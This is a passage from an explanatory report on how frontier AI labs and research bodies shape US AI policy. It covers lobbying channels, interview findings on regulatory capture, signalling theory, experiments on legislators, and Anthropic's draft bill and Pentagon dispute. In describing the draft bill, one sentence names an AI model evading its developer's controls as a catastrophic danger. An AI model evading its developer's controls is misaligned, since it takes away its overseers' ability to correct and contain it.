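# How AI labs and research organisations influence AI policy, and what makes each credible

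## Who tries to influence AI policy, and through which channels?

AI policy consists of the public rules for building, selling and using artificial intelligence, from statutes down to the decisions of the officials who apply them. Two kinds of organisation work hard to shape those rules. Companies that build the most capable AI models want rules they can work under, and some also ask governments to restrain the whole industry. Research organisations that study AI without building such models supply tests, figures and advice, and many have policy preferences of their own. Policymakers (legislators and their aides, ministers, officials, regulators) hear from both and often cannot check what they hear. The companies know their systems best and have the most money at stake. The research organisations have less to sell, but they still depend on funders.

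### The organisations

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs can deal directly with government. By October 2026, Anthropic's representatives had taken a draft federal law on frontier AI to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

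Research organisations come in several forms. METR, a non-profit in California, is an independent evaluator that tests labs' models, chiefly to measure how long a task a model can finish by itself. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington with free-market leanings, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. New York University's Center on Technology Policy tallies state legislation every year. It found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

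Some governments now test AI models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models for the British government, which has exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can attract technical staff. Although such an institute is part of the state, it is also one of several sources of advice for the legislators who write the rules.

Advocacy groups such as Engine, which represents startups, exist to win support for particular policies. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine complains that inconsistent state laws may force a startup with customers across the country to follow different rules in each state.

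In practice the labels overlap. On 1 December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology firms, published a survey of the year's state AI bills. Sorting bills by subject is research, but the survey's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), included a call from the association's state policy director for "a consistent national approach". The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gives legislators technical help, but it also offers them dozens of proposals ready to turn into bills and, in *I Want My OTA* (2026), campaigns openly for a new congressional office. A research organisation is one whose main output is study, measurement or advice, and whether a body like the federation qualifies is a matter of judgement.

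### Why legislators need outsiders

US state legislatures saw fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports over 600 for 2024 and 1,200 for 2025. For 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports 1,346 bills in 48 states, while Engine counts more than 1,500 in 45, so the trackers must differ in what they count or when. On either figure, legislators face many proposals on a subject few of them know.

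Congress is no better placed. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional aides in AI policy, told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. Kevin Kosar of AEI sees this as an old problem. In a parliamentary system, civil servants develop much of the policy, but in the American system Congress writes the laws, and its members and staff are seldom near the forefront of any science.

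Congress once had its own source of advice. In the 1960s its committees oversaw a growing research budget with help from executive branch experts, who would also be spending the money. Representatives Emilio Daddario and Charles Mosher spent years building support for an alternative, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It was governed by six members from each chamber, split equally between the parties. Committees set the questions, and the office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed it in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion piece in favour of rebuilding the office, Moran (2026) contrasts its absence with the lobbying strength of six of the largest technology companies, which together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

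Congress has since regained some technical expertise. The Government Accountability Office, its audit body, set up a science and technology team in 2019 and has enlarged it from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". In late October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer members' questions within two weeks. Earlier bills of this kind did not pass, and the new one specifies no funding (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern equivalent of the OTA would need about $100 million a year. Germany never closed its counterpart to the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. A revived American office would serve only Congress,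 so the states would have to find advice on their 1,346 bills elsewhere.

Companies supply much of the AI expertise that Congress lacks. Transformer describes company-sponsored briefings whose messages follow the sponsor's interests. These briefings are hard to replace because many of the people who understand AI work for firms whose pay Congress cannot match. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but whose revenue is affected by the rules on chip sales. Fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices provide some expertise from other sources, but a legislator who turns down a company's briefing may get no briefing at all.

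### From the agenda to enforcement

Outsiders can try to influence a rule long before or after the vote on it. A channel is any means they use to do so, such as a published study, a private meeting, a draft bill, a campaign donation or a comment to a regulator. Each channel suits some stages of policymaking better than others.

Agenda-setting is the earliest stage of policymaking, when policymakers decide which problems deserve a law and which remedies look reasonable. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how the industry influences American policy, and the experts mentioned agenda-setting most often. Interviewees described workshops where companies present certain AI harms to policymakers as the most important ones. They also described the argument that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. A company's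 own conduct can also set the agenda. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and experts worried that such announcements fix the starting point for regulation. Research organisations and advocacy groups compete to set the agenda through studies, statistics and press coverage.

The next stage is drafting the law. One of the interviewees, an executive at a European think tank, called the period before a proposal exists "potentially the most important" because it fixes what the law will look like. Several drafts appeared in Washington in 2026. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released one of nearly 270 pages. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose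 "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, an override of state law known as preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators had their own draft, which included a duty of care for AI firms, a power to block unsafe models and preemption. Anyone can respond to a draft that its sponsors publish, but if a lobbyist gives one to an aide in private, only people who hear of it can object.

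Most of a bill's text is settled by the time legislators vote on it. The channels that matter then are the ones that can affect how they vote, such as lobbying, donations, and campaigns that reach legislators through their voters. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that serve many purposes). Trade associations are also useful at this stage because they can make a position look like an industry consensus.

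A statute usually leaves the details to an agency or a standards body. Writing these details is slow and technical, which favours organisations that can afford to send people to every meeting. Many companies submitted comments when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its framework for managing AI risk. One interviewee suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of the bodies that write AI standards.

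Rules can still fail in enforcement. An interviewee from a philanthropic foundation recalled that Facebook's platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and that officials let breaches of the rules continue for as long as ten years because they didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Audits, test results, incident reports, lawsuits and job offers to the officials in charge all affect enforcement. Illinois has now given outside evaluators a role in it through a law that requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers.

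### Access, credibility and influence

An organisation has access when it can make its case to policymakers. Meeting registers record this access. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a figure that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. An organisation has influence when it leads policymakers to decide differently than they otherwise would have, which registers don't record. Its credibility is how ready policymakers are to believe it, which depends on what it knows, what it stands to gain, and whether anyone can check its claims.

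Anthropic has tried to influence AI policy by circulating a draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that the company confirmed it was circulating the text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. A company spokesperson defended the contents as "sensible policies" in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

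Many advocates of AI safety disagreed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as "on the defensive". So people who shared Anthropic's stated worries questioned its motives, despite its reputation for caution. These critics are mostly outside government, and their anger is only indirect evidence of what legislators came to think. Congress had passed no frontier AI law that could show the draft's influence. The draft may still have had some effect, for example by making a high threshold for government action look normal, but establishing that would require evidence from inside the negotiations.

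Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades Congress to pass a good law, or when Congress passes a bad law without industry influence. In the classic theory, which dates back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps rivals out. Wei and colleagues' definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules or none. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as the public interest. When Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 distinct goals, among them harm prevention, innovation, privacy and competitiveness. People who rank those goals differently will disagree about which laws result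 from capture.

### What the 17 interviews found

Wei, then a fellow at the research institute RAND, held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees stayed anonymous, since most of what companies do to influence policy leaves no public record. They included one serving and one former congressional aide, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The team did not approach anyone currently affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms of influence, asked whether any were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two colleagues coded the transcripts independently.

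| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Stress some problems, data or remedies over others, so that policymakers adopt the same framing | 15 |
| Advocacy | Put their case directly, in lobbying meetings, hearings or private dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steer research through funding and computing power, or promote scholars who already agree | 10 |
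| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems, or release selected ones | 9 |
| Status | Draw on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Shape coverage through sponsored content, joint events and contacts | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Pay into campaigns or offer personal benefits | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slow down the work of officials or standards bodies | 1 |
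| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Ideas and information rank well above money in this list. This fits the shortage of expertise in legislatures, because an aide who cannot check a company's account of its technology is likely to rely on it. A former congressional aide told Wei that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know the figures better than anyone. The former aide also said that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation, so adding experts to Congress does not favour all sides equally.

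Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured by industry, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

These findings are expert opinion, not measurements of influence. The higher count for agenda-setting (15, against 4 for donations) means that more interviewees thought it important in early 2024, not that it is nearly four times as powerful. The sample was not random and included nobody then working at a lab, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the replies. Since the questions concerned harmful influence by companies, the counts do not measure how far research organisations sway policy.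 Interviewees hardly mentioned enforcement, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, so there are now rules whose enforcement companies could influence by putting pressure on auditors and regulators, as some interviewees expected.

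## What makes a policymaker believe one source over another?

Information influences policymakers only if they believe it. A congressional aide usually cannot reproduce the work behind a frontier lab's claims about the dangers of its own models, an evaluator's figures or a think tank's forecast. But the aide can ask what the source stands to gain, and whether a source with different motives or information would have said the same thing. Economists and political scientists have developed a theory around these questions, and researchers have tested parts of it in experiments with legislators.

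### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with a sender who knows something a receiver does not, such as how dangerous a technology is. The sender transmits a message, and the receiver, who knows what the sender wants, then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth.

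Suppose that a danger can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger is great. An advocate knows the danger but always wants rules 0.1 stricter. For both, the loss from rules that are too strict or too lax grows with the square of the error. If the legislator took the advocate's figures at face value, the advocate would add 0.1 to each, so the legislator can't trust precise figures. The advocate can still be credible by saying only "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. The legislator then responds with the average of the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An advocate who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The advocate prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie.

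The smaller the gap between the advocate's and the legislator's interests, the more the advocate can convey. With a gap of 0.02, the advocate could distinguish as many as five grades of danger. With a gap of 0.25 or more, the legislator would learn nothing from any message. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing. The result still stands, although Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* corrected errors in the original proof.

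Two legislators can reasonably learn different amounts from the same report on AI risk. One who thinks the research organisation behind it has roughly the same goals as she does can take its details seriously, while a colleague from the opposing party who doesn't may learn only that the organisation is worried.

### The same warning from three sources

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a warning should move a listener. The chance of danger after a warning is

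P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

where P(warning) counts both the warnings that come when there is danger and those that come when there is none.

Suppose a policymaker thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, which means 200 dangerous models in every 1,000. A neutral source warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. That gives 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so a warning should raise the policymaker's estimate to 180 in 260, or 69%. A source that gains from alarm also warns in 90% of dangerous cases, but in 60% of safe ones. It gives 480 false warnings alongside the 180 correct ones, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. A source that loses by warning does so in only 60% of dangerous cases and 3% of safe ones. It gives 120 correct warnings and 24 false ones, so its warning should raise the estimate to 83%.

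| Source | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 60% | 3% | 83% | 9% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern holds generally. How much a warning should be believed depends on the ratio between the two warning rates, which is 9 for the neutral source, 1.5 for the source that gains from alarm and 20 for the one that loses by warning. The source that loses by warning misses many dangers, but its warnings deserve the most belief. Lawyers call this a statement against interest, and American courts accept some such statements even at second hand, because people seldom tell lies that harm themselves. Silence from the same source is the least reassuring, since it had a reason to keep quiet.

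A frontier lab could be either kind of source. A lab that warns about its own models may frighten customers, delay its releases and invite regulation, and a policymaker who thinks mainly of those losses will move towards 83%. But warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capability, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than the lab that asked for them. The warning may also influence investors. Fudan University analysts report that observers have linked Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown to its plans for a stock market listing. A policymaker who thinks mainly of those gains will stop at 27%. Both policymakers have reasoned correctly from the same warning, yet they end up 56 percentage points apart.

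If a policymaker thinks it equally likely that the lab gains or loses by warning, the warning raises her estimate of the danger only to 37%, which is below the midpoint between the two views. In this example, a source that gains from alarm warns in 66% of all cases, and a source that loses by warning does so in 14%. A warning is therefore evidence about the lab's motives as well as about the danger, and after hearing one, the chance that the lab gains from alarm rises from 50% to 82%. This is a problem for a sincere lab, because the more often it warns, the more it resembles an insincere one. Research organisations can have the same problem if listeners believe that their funding or press coverage depends on alarm.

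### Costs and proof

A sincere speaker can try to avoid suspicion by doing something an insincere one would not. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied this idea, known as costly signalling, to AI. Its brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they broke a promise, and distinguishes four kinds of cost.

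| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking the commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At the outset | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | In the future, as the commitment runs on | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the outset, though later actions can offset it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

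A costly action is evidence that a lab is careful only if a reckless lab would find it too costly to copy. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 to any lab, and postponing a release costs a careful lab 6 and a reckless one 15. Only the careful lab will postpone, so a legislator can tell them apart. If postponing cost each of them 6, both would do it, and the legislator would learn nothing from the delay. An outsider judging a signal therefore has to estimate what it would have cost a less scrupulous company, which is often difficult. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also showed what it could build, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect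 was larger.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a problem of "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also raises the possibility that a signal's meaning will change once people have an incentive to send it. A published safety policy may distinguish the first lab to adopt one but provide little information about the tenth.

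Even a signal that is honest today may not reassure anyone about the sender's future behaviour. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two obstacles. First, the gains from a decisive lead in AI could be so large that an aggressive government would make the sacrifices needed to look restrained, then break its word once it had the lead. Second, in the usual models of signalling, a sender's aims stay fixed, whereas governments change their personnel and individuals change their minds. Patell and Guest write about states, but a company can also acquire new investors or a new chief executive after making a promise, and breaking that promise may become more profitable. On this reasoning, a lab's voluntary commitment should persuade a legislator less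 than an arrangement that would also constrain the lab's future managers.

When policymakers can verify a claim, they don't have to guess at the source's motives. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this can lead even sources with unfavourable information to disclose it voluntarily. Suppose that every lab has a safety score that anyone can verify once it is published, and that each lab chooses whether to publish. The lab with the best score publishes. Legislators then assume that the remaining labs are worse on average than they had thought, which gives the second-best lab a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Legislators can therefore treat silence as evidence of a bad score, even though nobody has required the labs to publish.

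The argument holds only if listeners know that the information exists and can easily check it. In AI policy, often neither is true. A lab may not have run a given test, or may say that publishing the result would help attackers, and a legislator cannot tell a good reason for silence from a bad one. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed commonly complained about selective disclosure. If the law required labs to run a test and report that they had done so, silence about the score would be more revealing. The lab's motives also matter less when an independent evaluator can repeat the test.

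Lobbyists who meet the same legislators again and again have a reason not to lie to them. Being caught in a lie can end a lobbyist's career on Capitol Hill, and even a reputation for evasiveness reduces access. This restrains established lobbyists more than someone who needs a single favour, and it works only for claims that eventually prove true or false. People who forecast what AI will do in ten years may never be held to account for being wrong.

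### Help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argued that lobbyists mostly do something other than try to change policymakers' minds. Researchers had noticed since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their aim is persuasion. Vote buying did not explain it either. The typical donation from a political action committee was under $1,000, and one study that did connect money with votes put the price at $180 in extra contributions from farm groups during the 1985 farm bill debate. Congressional offices also regularly invite think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to give.

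Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. To change policy, a legislator has to draft amendments, negotiate and find votes. Each legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, and has too little staff time for them all. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and has time to spare for it, so can supply the legislator with analysis, political intelligence and labour.

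The kind of help a lobbyist offers affects how much effort a legislator's office puts into an issue. If the lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator was going to give anyway, the office saves time and may spend most of it on other priorities. If the lobbyist offers an idea for an amendment that an aide must help develop, the office has to put in its own effort to benefit, which leaves less for other issues. Hall and Deardorff compare this second arrangement to a matching grant and think it is more realistic. It implies that lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, ignore their opponents and seldom lobby the undecided, and that a group with no money but a good reputation for research will get access to legislators.

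Congressional aides who turn to the Foundation for American Innovation are looking for this kind of subsidy, as is any office that takes a ready-made proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. An organisation can affect which bills exist and how good they are without changing anyone's opinion. Credibility still matters, but the legislator's main concern is whether the organisation truly shares her goal. That is fairly easy to judge, because groups take public positions in their testimony, reports and press releases.

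Hall and Deardorff claim that persuasion can happen, but that the conditions for it are uncommon. Those conditions may be more common in AI policy than in farm subsidies, because many legislators have not yet decided what they want on AI. An undecided legislator has no allies to rely on, so has to judge each source by its knowledge and motives.

### Experiments on legislators

Experimenters can rarely observe a change in the law, so they have measured earlier steps, such as whether a legislator opens a link, grants a meeting or endorses a bill. An organisation may achieve all three and still lose the vote.

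The most direct test of credibility comes from outside AI policy. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, 81 members of a lower house in the Southeast were eligible for in-person briefings on bills to help military veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some of them, and a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave others the same information. Each legislator received briefings on four of 16 bills, chosen at random. The staffer's briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, by over 10 percentage points in the raw figures and by 4 points after correcting for a chance imbalance in which bills the briefings covered. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, although he was well connected in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 legislators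 assigned to him.

The other three experiments each covered about 200 legislators in a northeastern state. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet their support for education funding, but sent research sheets only to a randomly chosen group. In the third, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed a similar request with economic forecasts to some legislators but not the rest, and no one in either group tweeted. The information made no measurable difference in these experiments either.

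Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators discount what lobbyists tell them, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. However, they compared only one advocate with one staffer, so personality or seniority could explain some of the difference in how persuasive the two were. The staffer also worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus, and members may have seen him more as a colleague than as a neutral expert. Still, the finding strengthens the case for giving legislatures their own technical advisers, because advice from inside may be more persuasive as well as more plentiful.

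*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the main experiment on AI itself. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly varying the content. Some offices received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or one about the growing competition between the United States and China. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. They then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

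Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control email and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that either works better. (Schiff and Schiff round the effect of stories to 30% in their summary for a London School of Economics blog.) Legislators of both parties engaged as much with messages about ethics as with messages about economic competition. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law engaged more, and so did those in well-staffed legislatures. The legislatures with the fewest experts of their own are therefore also the hardest for outside advisers to reach.

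These percentages are increases relative to the control group, so a 34% rise does not mean that a third of legislators responded. All the emails came from a single think tank, so the experiment compared kinds of message and cannot show whether a lab would have done better or worse as the sender. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when legislators received far fewer appeals about AI. Stories also seem to attract legislators' attention on subjects other than AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails.

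Money, like a story, may win a policymaker's attention. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, asking them to meet about a dozen CREDO Action members who lived nearby. All of the prospective visitors had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three with similar records and picked one at random from each set. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other two described them as "local constituents". The emails were otherwise identical, and neither version suggested that anyone had given to the legislator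 receiving it.

| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label hardly affected whether a meeting took place, but it had a large effect on who attended. The counts behind the percentages are small (12.5% is eight offices out of 64, compared with three out of 127), but if the label had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide less than 1% of the time. The evidence for members of Congress alone is weaker, because chance would produce a gap at least as wide as theirs about 7% of the time.

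Kalla and Broockman measured access. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. These numbers are too small to show whether the better meetings had any effect. Access has little value in itself, but it gives a group the opportunity to influence the drafting of a bill, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* points out. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The results probably differ partly because the law requires officials to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

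### Whom the public and policymakers trust

In opinion polls, people trust universities far more than companies on AI, but the polls' sponsors often have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. For guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured AI researchers at universities and international bodies, and also trusted independent technology journalists and researchers at non-profits. One in five trusted nobody. The questionnaire had already described the risks of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI at some length, which may have affected the answers. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

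Carnegie California, a programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had YouGov survey 1,601 Californians in the summer of 2025. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data. Most of them still wanted industry to help set safety guidelines, along with government, universities and civil society. People can evidently distrust a company's motives and still want to hear what it knows. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) found that 67% of respondents trusted universities and research centres a lot or somewhat to ensure that AI is beneficial.

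Legislators may or may not follow voters' trust, so surveys of policymakers themselves are more useful, though scarcer. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of about 3,500 people in and around American government, including congressional staff, officials, judges, lobbyists and political journalists. It found that 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. The gap was wider for complete trust, at 44.1% against 9.9%. The Alfred P. Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations supported the research, as did two progressive groups, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress. The questions were about scientists in general, not AI researchers, whom Republicans might rate higher or lower.

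The parties differ in the research they cite as well as the sources they trust. Furnas and colleagues examined the scientific papers cited by think tanks and congressional committees, and found that documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite any science as those from right-leaning ones. In a later analysis, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that only 6.70% of papers were cited by both sides, when 14.08% would be expected if party made no difference. Policy documents that cited these shared papers tended to have more influence, though Furnas and Wang do not claim that the papers were the cause. It is therefore rare for a research organisation to be believed by both parties, and it is uncertain whether AI evaluators can keep that position as AI becomes a campaign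 issue.

Neither study compares labs with research organisations as sources on AI, and neither does the polling in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. But the polling does cover a source that the older theories left out, AI itself. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues. Republicans, who trust scientists less, used it more than Democrats (69% against 57%). Frontier labs make many of these tools, so a policymaker who discounts what a lab's lobbyists say may still get information from the lab's product.

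## What influence does a lab gain by releasing a frontier model?

A frontier lab can influence policymakers through the models it releases as well as the arguments it makes. A release lets officials see for themselves what AI can do. Because the lab built the model, only the lab can explain what it does and what might make it safer until outsiders have tested it. A government body that wants to use the model begins to depend on the lab, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A release can also determine which danger or opportunity officials discuss.

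Some of these advantages fade faster than others. A lab loses its exclusive knowledge of a model once outsiders can test it or a rival builds a similar one, and an agency stops depending on a product when it can buy a substitute. A topic that the release put on the agenda can stay there much longer.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 influenced policy mainly by showing people what the technology could do and getting policymakers to take up the issue. Anyone with a web browser could try it, including legislators. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Members of the European Parliament added rules for the models behind such chatbots to a draft AI Act that had mostly dealt with particular uses of AI. The release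 helped OpenAI get a hearing in Washington, but Congress never created the agency Altman proposed.

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought all four mechanisms into play within about three months, while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon relied on Anthropic before Mythos appeared. In early March 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

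The talks broke down, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported. The label bars a supplier's products from military contracts, and no American business had received it before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to challenge the label in court. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law behind it was narrow, so military contractors could still use Claude for work outside their military contracts. He also offered to supply the armed forces at nominal cost while they moved to other products.

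The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic for a time because it depended on Claude. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes a defence official as saying the talks continued only because "these guys are that good". But Anthropic did not obtain its two exceptions. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Google signed agreements covering "all lawful purposes", though both say their deals respect the same two limits. The Pentagon went on using Claude under older terms, without the latest updates. An agency's dependence gives a lab bargaining power only while the agency finds the lab's terms easier to accept than switching, and the Pentagon was willing to switch.

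In March a judge blocked the wider ban on government use of Anthropic's models, but in April an appeals court declined for the time being to suspend the Pentagon's label. So Anthropic could still do business with civilian agencies when it had a new model to show them.

### A model held back

Before announcing Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. A company official said the talks included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Anthropic's exclusive knowledge of the model at this stage gained it an early hearing from the agencies that would have to respond, a few weeks after the president had ordered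 the government to drop its products.

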